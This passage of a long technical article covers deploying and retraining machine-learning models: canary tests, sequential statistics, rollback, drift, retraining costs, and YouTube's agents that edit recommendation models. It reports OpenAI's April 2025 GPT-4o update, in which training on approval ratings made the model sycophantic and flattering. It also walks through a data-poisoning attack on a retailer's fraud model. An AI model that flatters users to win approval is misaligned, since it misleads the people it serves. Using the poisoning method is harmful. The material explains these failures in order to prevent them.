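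According to its documentation in May 2026, Foundry itself could send traffic to only one version at a time. Microsoft's *Implement progressive deployment strategies* shows how to split traffic in the underlying hosting service instead. In the October guide, Microsoft ranks splitting traffic below the rule about exact versions, which is sensible because a canary release is informative only if it tests the right version.

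How long the comparison takes depends on the size of the difference the retailer wants to detect. Suppose the incumbent gives the wrong delivery status in 1.0% of its answers, which a script can check against the order system, and the retailer wants to know if the challenger does so in 1.2%. The number of requests needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

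where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With 0.010 and 0.012, n is about 43,000. Because the difference is squared, halving it to 0.1 points raises the number to about 163,000.

Changes in rare events take larger samples to detect. In an older account of its automatic feature rollouts, Uber needed about 18,000 users across both groups to detect a 3% change in a metric that averaged around 0.8. The retailer needs 86,000 requests in total to detect a far larger relative change of 20%.

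The retailer's assistant answers 10,000 questions a day. The table shows how long the test would take at different traffic shares, and how long it would take to detect a much worse challenger with an error rate of 5%.

| Traffic to the challenger | Requests it needs to detect 1.2% | Time to detect 1.2% | Time to detect 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23,500 | 235 days | 2.3 days |
| 10% | 25,400 | 25 days | 6 hours |
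| 50% | 42,700 | 9 days | 80 minutes |

When the challenger receives a smaller share of traffic, it needs fewer requests because the incumbent handles so many that its error rate is known almost exactly. But a one-percent canary release can still detect only gross faults. In a week it covers 700 questions, which would produce seven errors on average at an error rate of 1.0% and eight or nine at 1.2%, so finding "no significant difference" after that week is very weak evidence that the two versions perform equally well.

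Finding small differences takes a randomised comparison on much more traffic, which puts more customers at risk. If the challenger's error rate really is 1.2%, the nine-day test causes about 85 extra errors. That is acceptable for wrong delivery dates, but perhaps not for wrong refunds. The test will also miss one in five challengers this bad, because its power is only 80%. Agents at YouTube already run live experiments on the models they manage, so software can do this step too.

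An average over all customers can also hide a fault that affects only a few. If 5% of the questions are in Dutch, a 1% canary release gets five Dutch questions a day, so the platform could move to full traffic with almost no evidence of how well the new version handles Dutch. It should set a minimum number of requests for each language before it widens the release.

### Checking the result while the test runs

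The calculation above assumes that the platform looks at the result only once, at the end. In practice people look earlier, because nine days is too long to wait to notice a serious failure, and a platform can look every minute. But each look at an ordinary test gives random variation another chance to cross the threshold. With two equally good versions, one look at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to 19% with ten evenly spaced looks and 37% with a hundred, and a false alarm is certain if the test never ends.

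*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a problem with Netflix's canary system. Its tests were valid only if run once per release, but developers ran them several times to try to catch faults early.

A sequential test uses a threshold that limits false alarms no matter how often the results are checked. In a simple version, the platform starts with a score of 1. After each answer from the challenger, it multiplies the score by the probability of that result at an error rate of 1.2%, divided by its probability at 1.0%. A wrong answer multiplies the score by 0.012 / 0.010 = 1.2, and a right one by 0.988 / 0.990 = 0.998. If the true error rate is 1.0%, the expected score stays at 1 after any number of answers. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The platform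 can therefore check after every answer and stop the release if the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

The worse the challenger is, the sooner the test stops. The score takes an average of about 16,000 answers to reach 20 if the challenger's true error rate is 1.2%, but about 400 if it is 5%. This example treats the incumbent's error rate as known, and a test that must estimate both rates needs more data. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops sequential tests for counts of events, such as errors or completed sign-ins. It argues for them on the grounds that a fault in a canary release harms customers until the release stops.

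To detect a small difference, sequential tests generally need a larger maximum sample than a test with a single planned analysis. If the challenger is sound, a sequential test that stops only when it finds a problem may also never end. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a second stopping rule, which ends the test once it can rule out any difference larger than a tolerance the developer sets.

They also argue that comparing averages is not enough. Suppose the incumbent always replies in 1.5 seconds, while the challenger replies in 1.1 seconds to 98% of customers and takes 20 seconds for the rest. Both average about 1.5 seconds, but one customer in fifty will probably give up on the challenger. Netflix had the same concern about the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. For every possible waiting time, its test checks whether a larger share of customers wait longer than that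 with the new version. If there is no waiting time for which this is true, the new version is at least as good for anyone who prefers shorter waits, however much they mind long ones.

Testing this broadly requires more data. With the general bounds that Lindon and colleagues start from, establishing a two-percentage-point difference in the share of slow replies would take about 22,000 requests in each group, even if the data were checked only once. A test aimed only at replies over ten seconds would need far fewer requests, but someone would have to think of that test in advance.

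Watching many metrics also causes more false alarms. A platform that tests 20 unrelated metrics at the 5% level would stop 64% of sound releases. It can correct for this by testing each metric at 0.25%, but it then takes longer to detect real faults. The retailer is better off with a few metrics that it cares about.

### What rollback can and cannot undo

If a new version fails a gate, rolling back on Foundry only requires switching the pointer that marks the active version, without a new deployment, according to Microsoft. Uber's platform rolls back automatically when error rates, response times or processor load cross a threshold. An unnecessary rollback usually causes only some delay, so a platform can roll back on weaker evidence than it needs to promote a version.

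The platform must keep the incumbent ready to take over until the slow metrics have arrived, which takes several weeks for the fraud model. It must also be able to reverse any changes it made to accommodate the new version. For example, if it adapted the checkout to the challenger's scale of fraud scores, it must change the checkout back when the incumbent takes over.

Rollback changes which version answers the next customer, but it does not undo what the challenger has already done. If a new chat assistant wrongly approves refunds for six hours before the platform withdraws it, those approvals remain in effect.

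| What remains | Example | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | Customers have written promises of refunds that the shop's policy doesn't allow | A list of the affected conversations, and a person who decides which promises to keep |
| Payments made | Some refunds have left the retailer's account | A delay or a daily cap on refunds during the canary release |
| Data written | The order system lists goods as returned that customers still have | The assistant's version number on every record, so that a script can find and correct them |
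| Models trained on the outputs | The demand forecast has learned from the false returns | The same version number in the training data, so that engineers can remove those rows and retrain |

Microsoft gives a similar warning about Foundry's toolboxes, which are versioned sets of tools that agents can call. Restoring an earlier version brings back the old configuration but doesn't necessarily reverse changes in the outside services behind the tools.

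Most of the safeguards in the table must be in place before the release starts. Some actions, such as issuing a refund, cannot be reversed, so the retailer might let the challenger draft refunds during the canary release while staff issue them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

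OpenAI put new versions through offline tests, safety tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff and a small randomised comparison with users. For one update, the offline results generally looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the staff testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these results and the testers' impressions, and it released the update.

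OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk and had research under way on related problems. The randomised comparison could not replace such a test, because its metrics included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of ratings to the model's training as a reward. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that counts approval, so a larger sample would have increased OpenAI's confidence in the result without correcting the bias.

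By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and the change took effect quickly. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI could not retract the answers that people had already read, some of them about personal matters.

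OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on trials and to let volunteers try some versions early. Giving testers more influence can hold up good versions, so someone still has to decide which objections matter. OpenAI's account includes no figure for how often testers have had doubts about versions that turned out fine, which makes the size of this problem hard to estimate.

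### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

The GPT-4o update went through a release process, but many changes to live systems don't. In the blog post *The Rollback Is the Product*, the developer paddo (2026) writes that configuration, data and automation triggered the previous year's worst outages, rather than code that a person had submitted. One of the largest outages began with an input file for a machine-learning model.

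Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites. One of its models scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to make a prediction. Software regenerated the file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of attack.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query built a file listing the features used by a machine-learning model. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that read the file had a limit of 200. The duplicates pushed the file past that limit, so the software crashed and visitors to customers' websites got error pages (Cloudflare, 2025).

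At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so the file was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack. An automated test had raised the alarm within minutes, at 11:31, but the team didn't stop the software from producing new files until 14:24. Before then, any good file they restored could have been replaced by a bad one within minutes. After stopping the software, they put an old file in place by hand, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing normally.

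The same file did not crash an older version of the software, but it caused every request to receive a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots by score therefore turned away large numbers of real visitors. A check on the distribution of scores would have detected this, but a rollback rule based on error pages would not.

Cloudflare already had the release checks it needed, but did not apply them to configuration files like this one. *Code Orange* (2025) describes how new software went first to the company's own employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. Each team defined in advance what counted as failure, and the system could roll back a release automatically. Configuration changes skipped these steps and reached the whole network within seconds. Another configuration change caused a 25-minute outage on 5 December, before the company had fixed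 this problem.

By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone that gives configuration changes the same gradual rollout, health checks and automatic rollback as software. If the software that loads the bot model's file can't read a new version, it now keeps using the last good one, or lets traffic through if there is none. Cloudflare expects that the same fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. Gradual rollout slows the response to attackers somewhat, but Cloudflare had concluded that near-instant changes were rarely necessary.

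The outage also slowed its own repair, because access to some of the tools engineers needed depended on systems that had failed. Cloudflare has since built emergency access to 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff. A managing platform has the same weakness if the agent that orders a rollback runs on the model that has failed.

### Which steps can run without a person

The gate Cloudflare lacked can be automated. A script can count the features in a file, try the file on a few servers and restore the old one if they crash. Most of a release can be automated too, including recording version numbers, copying traffic for a shadow run, assigning customers at random, calculating a sequential test and switching back. There are also too many releases for people to do this work by hand. Uber runs more than 20,000 training jobs a month. At the hosting company Vercel, paddo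 reports, coding agents trigger more than half of about six million deployments a day, although many of those are previews that never reach customers.

The gate OpenAI lacked depended on a judgement about harm, because no calculation on approval ratings could have revealed that approval was the wrong thing to measure. Somebody must make the same kind of judgement to set the 0.2-point difference in the sample-size formula, by deciding that a smaller rise in errors is tolerable. In an example from Microsoft's guide to progressive deployment, the new version of an agent that looks for security holes fails if it misses 15% more of them than the old one. The platform can apply that rule automatically, but only to code whose security holes are already known.

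Existing tools help least with the harms that are hardest to measure. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring methods were more mature for performance and drift than for responsible use, which includes fairness and privacy. The retailer can check its gates by deliberately building a bad challenger, such as an assistant told to agree with whatever the customer claims. If that version passes the offline tests, the gate cannot detect this fault, and the platform shouldn't rely on it to release new versions.

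Testing with planted faults covers only harms somebody has thought of. To find others, people have to try the new version themselves, as OpenAI's testers did. Microsoft's October guide has a person approve every release. That approval adds little if the person sees only the metrics the platform has already checked, and more if they have used the new version and can stop its release without metrics to justify the decision.

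## Detecting decline and retraining on new data

A version that passes every gate can still get worse later, because customers, suppliers and fraudsters change while the model stays the same. The platform has to detect the decline, identify its cause and determine whether retraining is worth the money. Retraining here means fitting a model with the same architecture and objective to newer data.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in the answer

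If x is the data the fraud model has about an order and y is whether the order was fraudulent, data drift is a change in P(x) and concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the chance that an order with given features is fraudulent. When the retailer opens a shop in Poland, the model starts to receive orders with Polish addresses and payment methods. If card fraud shows the same signs there as elsewhere, only P(x) has changed. But if a gang begins sending stolen goods to parcel lockers, P(y | x) changes. Locker orders look the same as they did last month, but one in twenty is now fraudulent, so the model's old prediction is wrong.

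A fault in the data can look like either kind of drift. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) define data corruption as an upstream fault that alters the features a model receives but not the relation it should learn. For example, a price field might switch from euros to cents.

A common check for data drift is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of one feature, such as order value. Let F₁(v) be the share of orders in the training period worth v or less, and F₂(v) the same share for recent orders. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

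D = max over v of |F₁(v) − F₂(v)|

With n old orders and m recent ones, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)). Suppose 60% of old orders and 57% of recent ones cost $50 or less, and the gap is no larger at any other amount, so D is 0.03. With 500 orders in each sample, the threshold is 0.086 and there is no alarm, but with 50,000 in each, the threshold is 0.0086 and the same shift sets one off. A large retailer will therefore get alarms for shifts too small to matter.

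A large shift in the inputs may not reduce accuracy if the model handles the new mix as well as the old. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran this test on a public set of 590,000 card transactions. It found shifts in 190 of 428 features, at a threshold where chance would produce fewer than one, yet the fraud model's performance did not consistently fall. Accuracy can also fall without a detectable shift in the inputs. If the gang's locker orders are few and look like everyone else's, no test on the inputs will find them.

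Testing features one at a time also misses changes in how they combine. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) compare all the features together by measuring how far the average recent input is from the average old one in the model's internal representation. They combine that distance with changes in the model's confidence to estimate the kind of drift. This narrows down the cause, but measuring how many answers are wrong requires labels.

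### When the labels arrive weeks late

Naveed and colleagues found that when true labels are missing, monitoring systems use shifts in the inputs and predictions as proxies for accuracy. If disputes take six weeks, then on 5 December the retailer can calculate the fraud model's accuracy only for orders placed up to 24 October.

The delay recurs at every step that needs labels. Sadeghian and colleagues add up the full cycle for a model that must pass two canary stages. The platform waits for the first labels after the change, collects enough labelled data to train on, and then waits for labels again in each stage. With a six-week delay, four weeks of training data and one week of traffic per stage, the cycle takes 6 + 4 + 7 + 7 = 24 weeks, during which fraudsters are likely to change their methods. A faster drift detector would not shorten the cycle, because the labels for training take ten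 weeks anyway.

The retailer can obtain some labels early. Lamaakal and colleagues draw a small random sample of recent cases, obtain the true answers and calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. For example, the retailer's staff could phone the cardholders who placed 500 randomly chosen recent orders. If the model was wrong about 10 of them, its error rate is at most about 3.4%, with 95% confidence for a single check. The researchers use a wider margin that remains valid however often the platform repeats the check. While the upper limit stays below a set tolerance, their controller makes only minor corrections. If the limit exceeds the tolerance, the controller hands cases to people and moves towards a rollback or retraining.

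The guarantee depends on random sampling. Checking only orders the model has already flagged as suspicious, or only the first disputes to arrive, would give a biased estimate. A sample of 500 is also too small to reliably detect a modest decline, such as half a percentage point, because its standard error at 90% accuracy is 1.3 points.

### What retraining has to earn

A fall of half a point can still be expensive. Suppose the retailer's delivery-date model makes 200,000 estimates a week, its accuracy has dropped by 0.5 points, and an error costs $2 on average in complaints and lost sales. The decline costs 200,000 × 0.005 × $2 = $2,000 a week. Retraining pays if

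weekly loss avoided × weeks of benefit > training + validation + chance of a bad release × its cost

If training and validation cost $3,000 and there is a 2% risk of a release failure costing $50,000, the right-hand side is $3,000 + $1,000 = $4,000. Retraining then pays for itself in two weeks. A release gate that halved the risk would cut the total to $3,500, excluding the cost of the gate.

The two-week payback assumes that the new version recovers all of the lost accuracy. If it recovers half, the payback takes four weeks, and if the cause is a broken data field, retraining may recover nothing. If the new version goes out of date after ten days, the benefit won't cover the $4,000 cost of retraining.

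A business can use the same figures to set a retraining schedule when accuracy declines steadily. Suppose accuracy falls by 0.125 points a week, which adds $500 to the weekly loss each week. Retraining every T weeks then costs $4,000/T per week in retraining and about $250 × T per week in errors. The total is lowest at T = √(4,000 / 250) = 4 weeks, at about $2,000 a week, compared with about $4,250 for weekly retraining.

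*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) sets up the decision in the same way, adding the cost of errors over a period to the cost of each retraining. The hard part is predicting the accuracy of a model that the platform hasn't trained yet. Companies typically have records of only 10 to 20 past models, so the researchers fit a simple regression to these records and account for its uncertainty. Their method beat the alternatives on seven datasets. Retraining whenever a detector found drift worked well when retraining was cheap, but it led to retraining far too often when retraining was expensive.

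### Schedules against triggers

Retraining on a regular schedule can also produce more accurate models than relying on a detector. Dasari ran 3,933 simulations that limited each policy to a fixed number of retrainings. For models that stay frozen between retrainings, a regular schedule did better than either kind of trigger after both sudden and gradual drift.

| Alternative policy | Schedule's lead after sudden drift | Schedule's lead after gradual drift |
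|---|---|---|
| Retrain when errors pass a threshold | 8.6 points | 9.8 points |
| Retrain when ADWIN, a statistical detector, finds a change in the errors | 9.0 points | 16.0 points |

The threshold policy used most of its retrainings responding to random noise before the drift began, while ADWIN missed most gradual change. When the data kept switching between two patterns, the triggers performed slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. If a schedule calls for retraining every 500 steps but training and deployment take 520, the platform skips every second retraining.

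None of the policies made a practical difference for models that learned from every new example as it arrived. But the simulations supplied each label immediately after the prediction, so this result may not hold for businesses whose labels arrive late. The fraud model, for example, would be learning from orders six weeks old.

Sadeghian and colleagues tested a more cautious policy on 13 data streams. It retrains only if a detector has fired, enough labels have arrived and measured accuracy has fallen. Otherwise it alerts a person. When one retraining was counted as equal to five prediction errors or fewer, the policies that retrained frequently did best. When it was counted as more, the cautious policy beat scheduled retraining, detector-triggered retraining and doing nothing on four streams, each within a limited range of values. The widest range was 162 to 1,984 errors per retraining.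 Retraining the delivery-date model costs $4,000, which equals 2,000 errors, but these ranges don't apply to it because one of the test streams had only about 18,000 cases in total, while the retailer has 200,000 a week.

In their experiment, removing the canary test improved the outcome on 11 of the 13 streams when retraining counted as much as a single error, because the test had rejected many versions that would have helped. This seems to count against canary releases, but the experiment weighted every error equally and included nothing like a $50,000 failure. Preventing that failure is much of the retailer's reason for using a canary release.

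Learned policies have weaker support so far. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, used a bandit algorithm to decide when to update a model that predicts late flights. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted delays that were real) and recall (the share of real delays that the model predicted). The algorithm scored higher than the fixed schedules, and late labels hardly changed its behaviour. But the flight model was barely better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 0.506 where chance gives 0.5, so it had little performance to lose from late labels. The number of updates depended heavily on the reward. The algorithm updated the model about 8 times when they rewarded gains in F1 and 169 times when they rewarded gains in accuracy.

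### A graduated response

Often a smaller correction is enough. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested several responses to drift and reports that, when drift harmed the model, the best ones moved only the decision threshold. For the fraud model, that is the score above which the platform holds an order.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares regular retraining over nine years with a policy that retrained or recalibrated the model only when there were signs of drift. The drift-based policy was slightly less accurate, with an AUC of 0.641 against 0.661. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The study reports a cost of 12 units for the drift-based policy and 45 for regular retraining. The one retraining and two recalibrations it lists for the drift-based policy would cost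 7 units at the study's own prices, so one of those figures is wrong, but either total is far below 45.

*Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step sequence of such responses for future mobile networks, where small models control the radio equipment and a language model supervises them. When a small model gets worse, the language model tries the least demanding remedy first and moves to the next if that fails. The table applies the four steps to the fraud model.

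| Step | Action for the fraud model | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | Update the averages that put order values on a common scale | Fraudsters have changed their methods |
| Fine-tune | Train a small set of added parameters on recent orders | Labels are late, or the data are corrupt |
| Swap | Bring in the best alternative from the model register | The alternative learned from the same old data |
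| Fall back to fixed rules | Hold every order over $300 that goes to a new address | The rules miss more fraud and hold up more honest customers |

The researchers tested this on one workstation, with simulated agents and a simulated register. When they injected drift, the detector fired and the system moved from recalibration through to a model swap, logging each step. This shows that the steps can run in sequence. The emulation recorded only that the detector had fired. The researchers left the type of test, the alarm threshold and the length of the monitoring window to a deployment study, and those settings determine how often a live network would replace a healthy model.

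A platform also needs to check for faulty input data before it attempts any correction. If a field has switched from euros to cents, recalibration hides the fault and fine-tuning trains the model on the faulty data. The policy of Sadeghian and colleagues restores the old model if it detects corrupt inputs during a canary test. It then blocks retraining until 200 cases in a row look clean or a time limit runs out. A platform could apply the same rule before any correction and report the fault to an engineer.

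### A simulated recovery

*Trustworthy Self-Composable Big-Data-as-a-Service* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Lamichhane, June 2026) describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents built a model to detect faulty sensors, prepared it for deployment and monitored it. The researchers shifted the inputs from the fourth monitoring period on, and the model's F1 score was 0.495. The agents detected the drift at once, retrained the model and reset its threshold, and one period later the score was 0.667. The whole workflow needed one human approval.

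The researchers' hand-built comparison model scored 0.681 both after the drift and after recovery. The agents recovered most of the performance their own model had lost, but the hand-built model still did better.

The researchers generated the data themselves, ran the experiment with one random seed and knew when the drift began. Real drift has no marked start and may change the correct answers, but this experiment changed only the inputs. A model whose labels take six weeks to arrive also couldn't recover within one period. One short stream without false alarms is little evidence of how a year of monitoring 40 models would go, and the single approval doesn't show whether the person would have noticed a bad version.

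### Models that shape their own training data

The simulated sensors also didn't react to the model. A shop's customers do, and so do its fraudsters.

Blocked orders never produce disputes, so an automatic retraining system lacks their true labels. If it labels them all as fraud, the next version learns to repeat the old version's mistakes. If it leaves them out, the training data contain almost no examples of the fraud that the model stops best, and the next version may approve such orders until the disputes arrive. Fraudsters make this worse by abandoning the methods the model blocks and returning to them when it blocks less.

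The chat assistant can learn from its own output more directly. Suppose it tells customers that they have 60 days to return goods when the policy is 30, and the retailer fine-tunes the next version on its chat logs. The wrong answer then appears in the training data hundreds of times as an example to follow. The retailer can prevent this by marking which answers a model wrote and training only on those that staff have checked.

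Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general theory. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. One of their examples is a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. In a simple version, suppose the default rate is 5% plus half of whatever rate the bank's model predicts:

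observed rate = 0.05 + 0.5 × predicted rate

If the model predicts a default rate of 5%, the bank observes 7.5%. It retrains the model to predict 7.5% and then observes 8.75%. Each round halves the remaining gap until the prediction settles at 0.05 / (1 − 0.5) = 10%. At that point the prediction matches the outcome, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. An accuracy monitor would detect no error, although half of the defaults come from the interest rates the model led the bank to charge.

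Retraining settles in the bank example because the data shift only half as much as the prediction does. The general theorem requires ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the loss function curves, and β how fast its gradient can change. For squared error in the bank example, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5. If the data respond too strongly, retraining may never settle. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Each retraining fits the last outcome and causes the opposite one, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A fraud model that repeatedly blocks a trick and then stops blocking it after retraining behaves much like this.

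*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a variant of retraining that limits how far each version can move from the last. This can reduce such swings, but in the bank example it would lead to the same 10%, only more slowly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that repeated retraining can settle on a model that is far from the best available once each model's effect on the data is taken into account. The original paper proves that the two are close when that effect is weak and the loss function is suitably curved. A platform would first have to recognise that its own model is causing the drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses this detection problem for data streams.

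### Poisoned data and random samples

Automatic retraining also lets an attacker change the model through data poisoning, the deliberate placing of training examples that make a model worse. Suppose new accounts place 200 gift-card orders a week, of which 20 are fraudulent, and the platform holds orders with an estimated risk above 5%. These orders have a risk of 10%, so it holds them. A gang then uses its own money to buy 300 gift cards from new accounts for $10 each. The fraud rate in the new training data falls to 20 in 500, or 4%, and the retrained model lets such orders through. The gang has spent $3,000 but still has the gift cards, and it can now buy more with stolen payment cards.

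Every record in that attack is accurate, so a check for corrupt data finds nothing. Such checks are generally weak against subtle changes. The input filter that Sadeghian and colleagues built caught 99.9% of crude corruption but only 0.5% of a kind they had designed to evade it. The retailer can limit how much any group of linked accounts, devices or addresses counts in training. It can also keep a fixed set of confirmed frauds from earlier years and reject a retrained version that misses many more of them than the previous version did.

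The best remedy for blocked orders is to release a few at random. Suppose the retailer blocks 500 orders a week and releases 4% of them, or 20. If 14 are fraudulent at $100 each, the sample costs $1,400 a week, less the profit on the other six. In training, each released order counts 25 times because it represents 25 blocked orders. After ten weeks the retailer has 200 released orders and can estimate that 30% of the orders it blocks come from honest customers, give or take six points. It could cut the cost by releasing only orders under $50, but it would then learn nothing about the expensive ones, where a wrong decision costs most.

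## Agents that redesign the models they manage

Retraining a model on newer data does not fix a flaw in its design. Suppose the retailer's search model learns from clicks. Shoppers often click on a very cheap pair of headphones, read the reviews and leave. Newer data contain more of those clicks, so every retrained version puts the headphones near the top. To fix this, someone has to change the recipe, for instance by training the model on purchases that customers keep. A recipe includes the model's architecture, its optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights during training) and its objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve).

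AutoML tools can change parts of a model's design or training, but only by choosing from options that people defined in advance. The agents at YouTube, Meta and LinkedIn edit the code itself, so they can try layers or objectives outside any predefined set.

### A search inside a search

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe YouTube's version of the problem as two nested searches. The inner search is ordinary training. Given data D and a recipe Φ, it finds the weights θ with the lowest loss on a proxy objective:

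θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimises L(D; θ, Φ)

The outer search looks for the recipe whose trained model does best on the business metric M:

Φ* = the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

G stands for quantities the company wants to limit, such as training cost, and C stands for the limits. Scheduled retraining repeats the inner search with new data without changing Φ.

The inner search is easy to direct because the training software can calculate which way to move each weight to reduce the loss. No such calculation is available for the outer search. M depends on what users do over days or weeks, so to measure it once, the platform must train a model, show its results to users and wait. If the retailer can run four live tests at a time and each takes nine days, it can measure M about 160 times a year. It therefore needs an offline score that is quick to compute to choose which recipes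 to test live, though a recipe that scores well offline may still not improve M.

### YouTube's two agents

YouTube's system works mainly on the model that ranks videos on the watch page. Wang and colleagues built the system on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and split its work between two agents, one for offline scores and one for live tests.

The offline agent runs every day and activates every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score the results. It uses three specialised prompts, or personas, one each for the optimiser, the architecture and the reward (the objective in reinforcement learning). Each persona changes roughly ten lines of a model definition about a thousand lines long. An agent that had to read the whole codebase began to make things up at around 400,000 tokens (word fragments).

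The agent writes only the lines it is changing, because it often dropped settings or introduced syntax errors when it had to write out the full configuration. It also tended to propose trivial changes, such as a learning rate of 0.11 after one of 0.1, so the engineers prompt it for a set number of proposals in each of three categories: exploration, exploitation and innovation.

The online agent runs once a day and takes the best candidates through five phases:

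1. Selection: it ranks all the candidates on record and picks the top few, using live results where they exist.
2. Training: it trains the newly chosen candidates and checks that training has converged.
3. Live experiment: it sends them a share of production traffic.
4. Recording: it collects the business metrics from the running experiments.
5. Cleanup: it ends the experiments of candidates that have dropped out of the top group and frees their computing resources.

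Its prompt also contains guardrails, such as an instruction not to let a certain metric rise by more than 1%, but these work only if the language model follows them. An ordinary program that ended any experiment that exceeded the limit would be a firmer control, and the retailer would want one for metrics such as the share of orders that customers return.

Both agents read the experiment journal, a shared record of every configuration, its offline score and any live results. To test how much the journal matters, Wang and colleagues had several versions of the agent improve an optimiser, with six runs of 70 ideas each. With the full journal, sorted by score, the agent reached an average normalised loss of −0.84, where lower is better. The loss was 1.05 without any history and 0.85 with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Not telling the agent that it is an expert engineer raised the loss only to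 −0.52, and the intervals for the two versions overlap almost entirely, although the researchers call that instruction critical.

### What the agents gained

The table lists the changes this process produced, with 95% intervals. The last two rows come from a different part of YouTube, where the same system had to learn a new data set and model.

| Change | Effect on the YouTube-wide metric | Effect on the metric for that part of the site |
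|---|---|---|
| New optimiser (RMSprop) | +0.06% [+0.03, +0.09] | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
| Training 4 times as fast | −0.01% [−0.05, +0.03] | +0.06% [−0.02, +0.13] |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% [−0.03, +0.05] | +0.09% [+0.04, +0.15] |
| Gated architecture, in which one branch scales another | +0.06% [+0.02, +0.11] | +0.14% [+0.08, +0.21] |
| Refinement of the gates | −0.02% [−0.05, +0.01] | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
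| New reward | +0.05% [+0.02, +0.08] | +0.17% [+0.13, +0.22] |
| Tuning of the reward's settings | +0.05% [+0.01, +0.08] | +0.21% [+0.13, +0.29] |
| Second area: new optimiser (FTRL) | +0.03% [+0.01, +0.05] | +0.16% [+0.06, +0.26] |
| Second area: Wide & Deep architecture | +0.08% [+0.04, +0.13] | +1.10% [+0.98, +1.22] |

Gains of a few hundredths of a percent are normal for a system that engineers have tuned for years. Wang and colleagues compared the agents' improvements with the launches engineers had produced by hand over six months. On average, the agents' changes beat 64% of those launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the local one. The comparison covers only changes that launched, so it does not show how many live experiments the agents used for each success, or how well the engineers would have done with as many attempts.

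The agents run about 100 experiments a week, against 1 to 10 for engineers working by hand, though both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, or some $8 per experiment at that rate. This excludes the computing needed to train and serve each candidate model, which costs the same whether an agent or an engineer proposed it. Ten times as many experiments therefore need about ten times as much computing.

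Wang and colleagues leave two steps to people. An engineer gives the offline agent the initial research idea, and an engineer reviews the metrics from the live experiments at the end.

### When an agent rewrites the reward

YouTube's agent also changed the reward, which defines the model's objective, while the optimiser and the architecture affect how well the model learns it. The old reward was (factor A + factor B) × expression C, and the agent multiplied it by a new factor based on a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with the site.

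Wang and colleagues don't name the signal, but the new factor has the form max(a, 1 − max(0, x)/b). It equals 1 when x is zero and falls as x rises, until it reaches the floor a. Suppose x is the number of minutes since the viewer last touched the screen, a is 0.2, b is 50, and the rest of the reward is the minutes watched. The old reward gives 40 points for a viewer who falls asleep and lets 40 minutes of video play, and 20 for one who watches 20 minutes and picks each video. The new reward gives 40 × 0.2 = 8 points for the sleeping viewer and still gives 20 for the active one, so a model trained on it will learn to recommend different videos.

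The agent finds such factors by querying the logs of user behaviour. In one example, it tests whether people watch videos for longer if they also share them. It can't then use the training loss to score the new reward, because a model that predicts only clicks has an easier task, and so a lower loss, than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction. The agent instead uses a separate metric, such as the correlation between the model's predictions and long watches.

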